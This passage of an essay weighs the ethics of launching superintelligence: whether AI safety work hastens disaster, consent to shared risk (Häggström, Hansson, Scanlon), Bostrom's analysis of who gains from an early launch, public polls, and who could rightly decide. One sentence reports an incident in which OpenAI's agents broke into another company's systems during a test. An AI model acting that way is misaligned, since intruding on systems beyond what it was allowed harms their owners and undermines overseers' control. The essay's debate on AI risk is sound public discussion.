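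They present this as a puzzle and discuss three kinds of reply. Optimists deny the first premise and say safety can improve faster than the danger grows. If the yearly chance of failure started at 2 percent and halved every year, the chance that AI ever failed would be only about 4 percent. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last, while causing damage requires no precision. AI could help with safety, but it would also become better at causing harm, and even a brief period when its ability to cause harm exceeded its ability to prevent it could be disastrous.

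They may be right that the risk will never reach zero. But if it stayed at 0.1 percent a year, the average wait before a failure would be about a thousand years. Those years would be worth having, even if the eventual failure were worse. The argument ranks outcomes mainly by how bad the first failure is and gives too little weight to how much time people have before it.

A second reply accepts that failures will happen and tries to limit the damage, like a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues object that such measures can make the time of failure less predictable, which raises the average damage if damage grows at an increasing rate. Suppose it grows with the square of time, so that a failure after ten years does 100 units of damage. If the failure is instead equally likely to come after five years or fifteen, the average damage is (25 + 225)/2 = 125 units. The objection is fair,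 but a measure that halved the damage of any failure would still be well worth having. Cappelen and colleagues also accept that some measures do both jobs, like handholds that help a climber go up and also slow her fall.

The third reply is to consider later failures as well as the first. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who will destroy a town and a city whatever we do, but whom we can stop from destroying a village first. If we save the village, the first attack is larger, but fewer people die in total. They answer that an early AI disaster might prevent a later one by making people more careful. That could happen, but people can also learn from failures that kill nobody. Scripps News reports that concern about AI safety grew in 2026 after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test.

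The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that superintelligence is inevitable. Withholding safety work, like refusing a climber chalk, helps only if AI cannot become much more powerful without it. If people will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides, then withholding safety work won't keep AI weak, and the third premise is false for the failures that matter most. If withholding it could keep AI weak, then superintelligence is not inevitable, and it would be better to directly stop AI from becoming more powerful than to wait for it to fail.

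The argument is more convincing as a warning about which safety work to do. Making a model reliable enough to sell can help fund a more dangerous one. A company that joins the race to improve safety should therefore count that effect as a harm, and put more of its effort into work that would still protect people if a much stronger system failed.

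## Who may accept the risk on everyone's behalf?

Even if a company could show that launching superintelligence would improve the prospects of almost everyone alive, it would still lack the consent that a surgeon gets from a patient. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The idea is reckless, but the driver at least asks his passengers. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives his company's AI might endanger.

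The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a precedent for taking such a risk on everyone's behalf. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found this very unlikely, though their report called for further work. The people in charge went ahead with the test, although they did not know, as we do now, that the atmosphere could not catch fire.

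People who agree on the size of a risk may still disagree about accepting it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI, and puts his own at 2 percent. Häggström thinks the present risk is far above any level he could accept. He also warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because the risks accumulate. An expert may know better than others how dangerous a system is, but that gives her no special authority to choose everyone's Faust parameter.

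### Consent and fair exchange

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that expected value ignores who bears a risk and who benefits from it. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he gives the example of a gas leak in a factory. A repairman could stop it, but he would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. The alternative is to release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. Sending the repairman would cause 0.9 deaths on average, and releasing the gas would cause ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send the repairman, because sending him would be unfair and would infringe his rights.

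Launching superintelligence would be fairer than this in one respect, since the builders would face the same risk of extinction as everyone else. But Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends asking who is exposed to a risk, who benefits and who decides. The heads of AI companies belong to all three groups. Most other people are exposed to the risk and may or may not benefit, but have no say in the decision.

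Hansson starts from the presumption that each of us has a right not to be exposed to danger by others. If the right had no exceptions, nobody could drive, because every driver has a small chance of killing a stranger. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each resident a veto over all the traffic in town and produce what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) calls "a society of stalemates". The philosopher Robert Nozick saw a difficulty with ignoring risks below some limit. Traditional theories of rights forbid stealing even a pin, so they offer no obvious way to set that limit.

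Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility, which leads back to calculations like Bostrom's. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Reasonable people might follow either rule, so hypothetical consent does not settle what we may do to people.

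Hansson's own solution is a fair exchange of risks. For example, I may expose you to the risk of my driving if you may do the same to me. The risks can also be of different kinds, as when two people each live near a factory that makes something the other uses. But a system of such exchanges could benefit everyone a little while one class does all the dangerous work and another takes most of the gains. Hansson therefore allows people to impose a risk on someone only as part of an equitable system that works to that person's advantage.

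By this standard, a company would have to show each person that a launch was good for her and gave her a fair share of the benefits. The company might promise to share them, but it is unclear who could enforce that promise once the company controlled a superintelligence.

The risk from superintelligence differs from the risks of cars and aeroplanes, which a defender of AI companies may cite as technologies we allow without asking for everyone's permission. When a driver kills someone, a court can punish him, an insurer can pay the family, and a government can change the rules. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to compensate or to learn from the mistake. Hansson adds that road accidents are so common that the policy with the fewest expected deaths will almost certainly cause the fewest actual deaths. This does not hold for nuclear war, and would not hold for extinction,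 because chance evens out only over many events.

These differences justify a much stricter standard for superintelligence than for cars, though not a veto for every person. With a veto, one healthy young man could deny treatment to everyone who was dying. Häggström also rejects a veto, because it would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people rich. He asks instead for democratic consent. He thinks this would require elections fought largely over AI risk and voters who understood that risk, and in August 2025 he saw neither.

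### Could anyone reasonably object?

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, contractualism, someone can object to a principle only because of how it affects her personally. Many small objections do not add up to a large one, so nobody has to accept a terrible burden merely because it brings small benefits to millions.

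Contractualists disagree about whether to compare people's complaints before or after they know how things will turn out. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen, 2019) discusses Johann Frick's case of a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. With another, each child has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying and otherwise escapes unharmed. Beforehand, every child has reason to prefer the riskier vaccine, but afterwards about 1,000 children are dead, and each of them has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg would have had.

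Judging afterwards therefore seems to forbid the vaccine that most people would choose, and critics say it would also forbid aviation and bridge building. Scanlon tried to avoid this result by asking whether people had taken reasonable precautions. Judging beforehand could instead permit too much, including forced medical experiments on a few people picked at random, because everyone's prospects might improve if the chance of being picked were small enough. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

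A launch is easier to justify if we judge it by each person's prospects beforehand. In Bostrom's simplest model, someone with 60 years left who faces a 10 percent risk from the launch can expect 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years, so she has no complaint about her own prospects. But someone with 40 years left who will never receive the treatments can expect only 0.9 × 40 = 36 years, and she can reasonably object, however much other people gain on average.

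Judging beforehand also misses what is special about extinction. Suppose the riskier vaccine had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all million children, instead of killing about 1,000 of them for certain. Each child's risk would be the same, so each would have the same complaint. Yet many people would find this version worse, because it could wipe out a generation. They could not object on that ground under Scanlon's theory, which excludes adding up complaints and appealing to impersonal values such as humanity's survival. Someone who opposes a launch for the sake of humanity's future therefore needs a moral argument from outside contractualism.

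### Who gains from an early launch?

Bostrom also concludes that, based on their own interests, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence launched sooner than people who are young and comfortable should.

The conflict between older and younger people can be large. Under the simple waiting model, with a risk that starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a 13-year delay takes about 363 years of expected life from someone with ten years left and adds about 285 for someone with sixty years left. If there are three younger people for every older one, the delay increases the group's total. A planner who gave priority to the worst off would launch immediately only if she gave each of the older person's years at least 2.4 times the weight of a younger person's.

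Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations, so he rejects the idea that their youth gives people in poor countries a reason to prefer delay. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest, and allowing for age narrows this gap but does not close it.

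Giving priority to the worst off also requires a way to decide who they are. Bostrom considers four ways to take length of life into account.

| What makes someone worse off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| Having fewer years left | The old and the sick | Earlier |
| Having lived fewer years so far | The young | Later |
| Having a shorter life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
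| Dying before about 70 | The young | Much later |

Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have the same disease, which will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong to say that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim merely because of having lived fewer years. Bostrom also rejects the fourth measure, because he denies that years after 70 add little.

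His case for an early launch on behalf of the worst off assumes that they would share in the benefits. For a poor woman with 30 years left who discounts the future at 3 percent a year, a launch with a 20 percent risk improves her prospects only if she has at least about a 24 percent chance of receiving the treatments. If poor people are the least likely to receive them, giving priority to the worst off could favour delay, at least until there is a credible plan for distributing the treatments.

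### What does the public want?

The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a ban on development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and public figures on both the left and the right. Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's head, said in the institute's announcement that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable.

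The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October and published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

- 64 percent thought that people should not develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never develop it.
- 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.
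- 73 percent favoured slow, heavily regulated development, and 12 percent opposed strong regulation.
- 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent of respondents said superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34 percent said it should be developed only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controllable. Together, 64 percent opposed developing it now, but only the first group wanted to give it up permanently. We can't tell from either answer how much risk people would regard as safe, or how many years they would wait for better medicine while safety improved.

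Campaigners can make the same figures sound more dramatic. According to Fortune (2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not support fast, unregulated development, including people who wanted quick development under moderate rules and people who had no opinion.

The institute campaigns for a ban, so independent polls are a useful check, and it cites several from 2025. In a Quinnipiac poll, 44 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 38 percent expected the opposite. In a YouGov poll on AI's effect on society, 40 percent expected it to be negative and 29 percent positive. The pessimists' lead was nearly twice as large in the YouGov poll. The two polls took place only about a month apart, so the wording may have mattered.

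Questions about catastrophe vary even more. In the institute's survey, two thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause "significant harm to humanity" without proper safeguards. YouGov found that 37 percent were concerned that AI could end the human race. Someone could believe the first without the second. In Elon University's *Poll*, presented in September 2025, Americans expected AI to do more harm than good to all twelve human capacities covered, such as social and emotional intelligence. That is evidence of general unease, but not much evidence of whether people would accept a risk of extinction for a much longer life.

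These polls make it hard for American developers to claim that the public silently consents to their work. They are weaker evidence of what people would choose after thinking about it, and they are no evidence about people in other countries. But the institute found that respondents who knew more about AI tended to see both its benefits and its dangers, and wanted tighter safeguards. So better information might not make people more willing to take the risk.

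### Who could decide?

The table compares three possible deciders.

| Decider | Whom it answers to | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Its owners, within the law | Launch or withhold its own system |
| National government | Its citizens, if elections are free | Permit or stop work within its borders |
| International body | Its member governments | Set limits for all members, if they give it the power |

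Developers have the weakest claim to decide for everyone, although they may be the first to face the choice. Nobody elected them, and the rewards of being first could distort their judgement. In a Pew survey that the institute cites, 59 percent of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

An elected government has a better claim, because voters can remove it and courts can restrain it. But an American president who approved a launch would be accepting the risk for billions of people who had no vote. Bostrom observes that voters and governments care relatively little about people in other countries. A government that expected its country to get most of the benefits might therefore accept a risk that would be unreasonable for everyone else.

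An international body could represent far more of the people at risk. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies very close behind. Scientists are well placed to estimate the danger, but they have no special authority to decide how much of it other people should accept. The Statement on Superintelligence sensibly treats scientific consensus and public support as separate conditions, though it does not define "strong" support or specify whose support counts.

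Government representatives could make the decision instead, but some governments do not answer to their people. If each country had one vote, small countries would have far more influence per person than India or China. A worldwide vote would come closest to the majority consent that Häggström wants, but many governments would not hold it fairly. A body strong enough to stop every secret project might also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that the control needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

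Stopping requires less authority than launching. A company needs nobody's permission to withhold its own system, and a government can ban dangerous work within its borders as it bans other dangerous activities. A launch exposes everyone to the risk, and if it proves fatal, no later vote can reverse it. Someone who is dying could answer that her death during a delay would also be irreversible. That gives her a strong claim to a prompt decision and a voice in it, but it does not give an AI company the right to decide for her.
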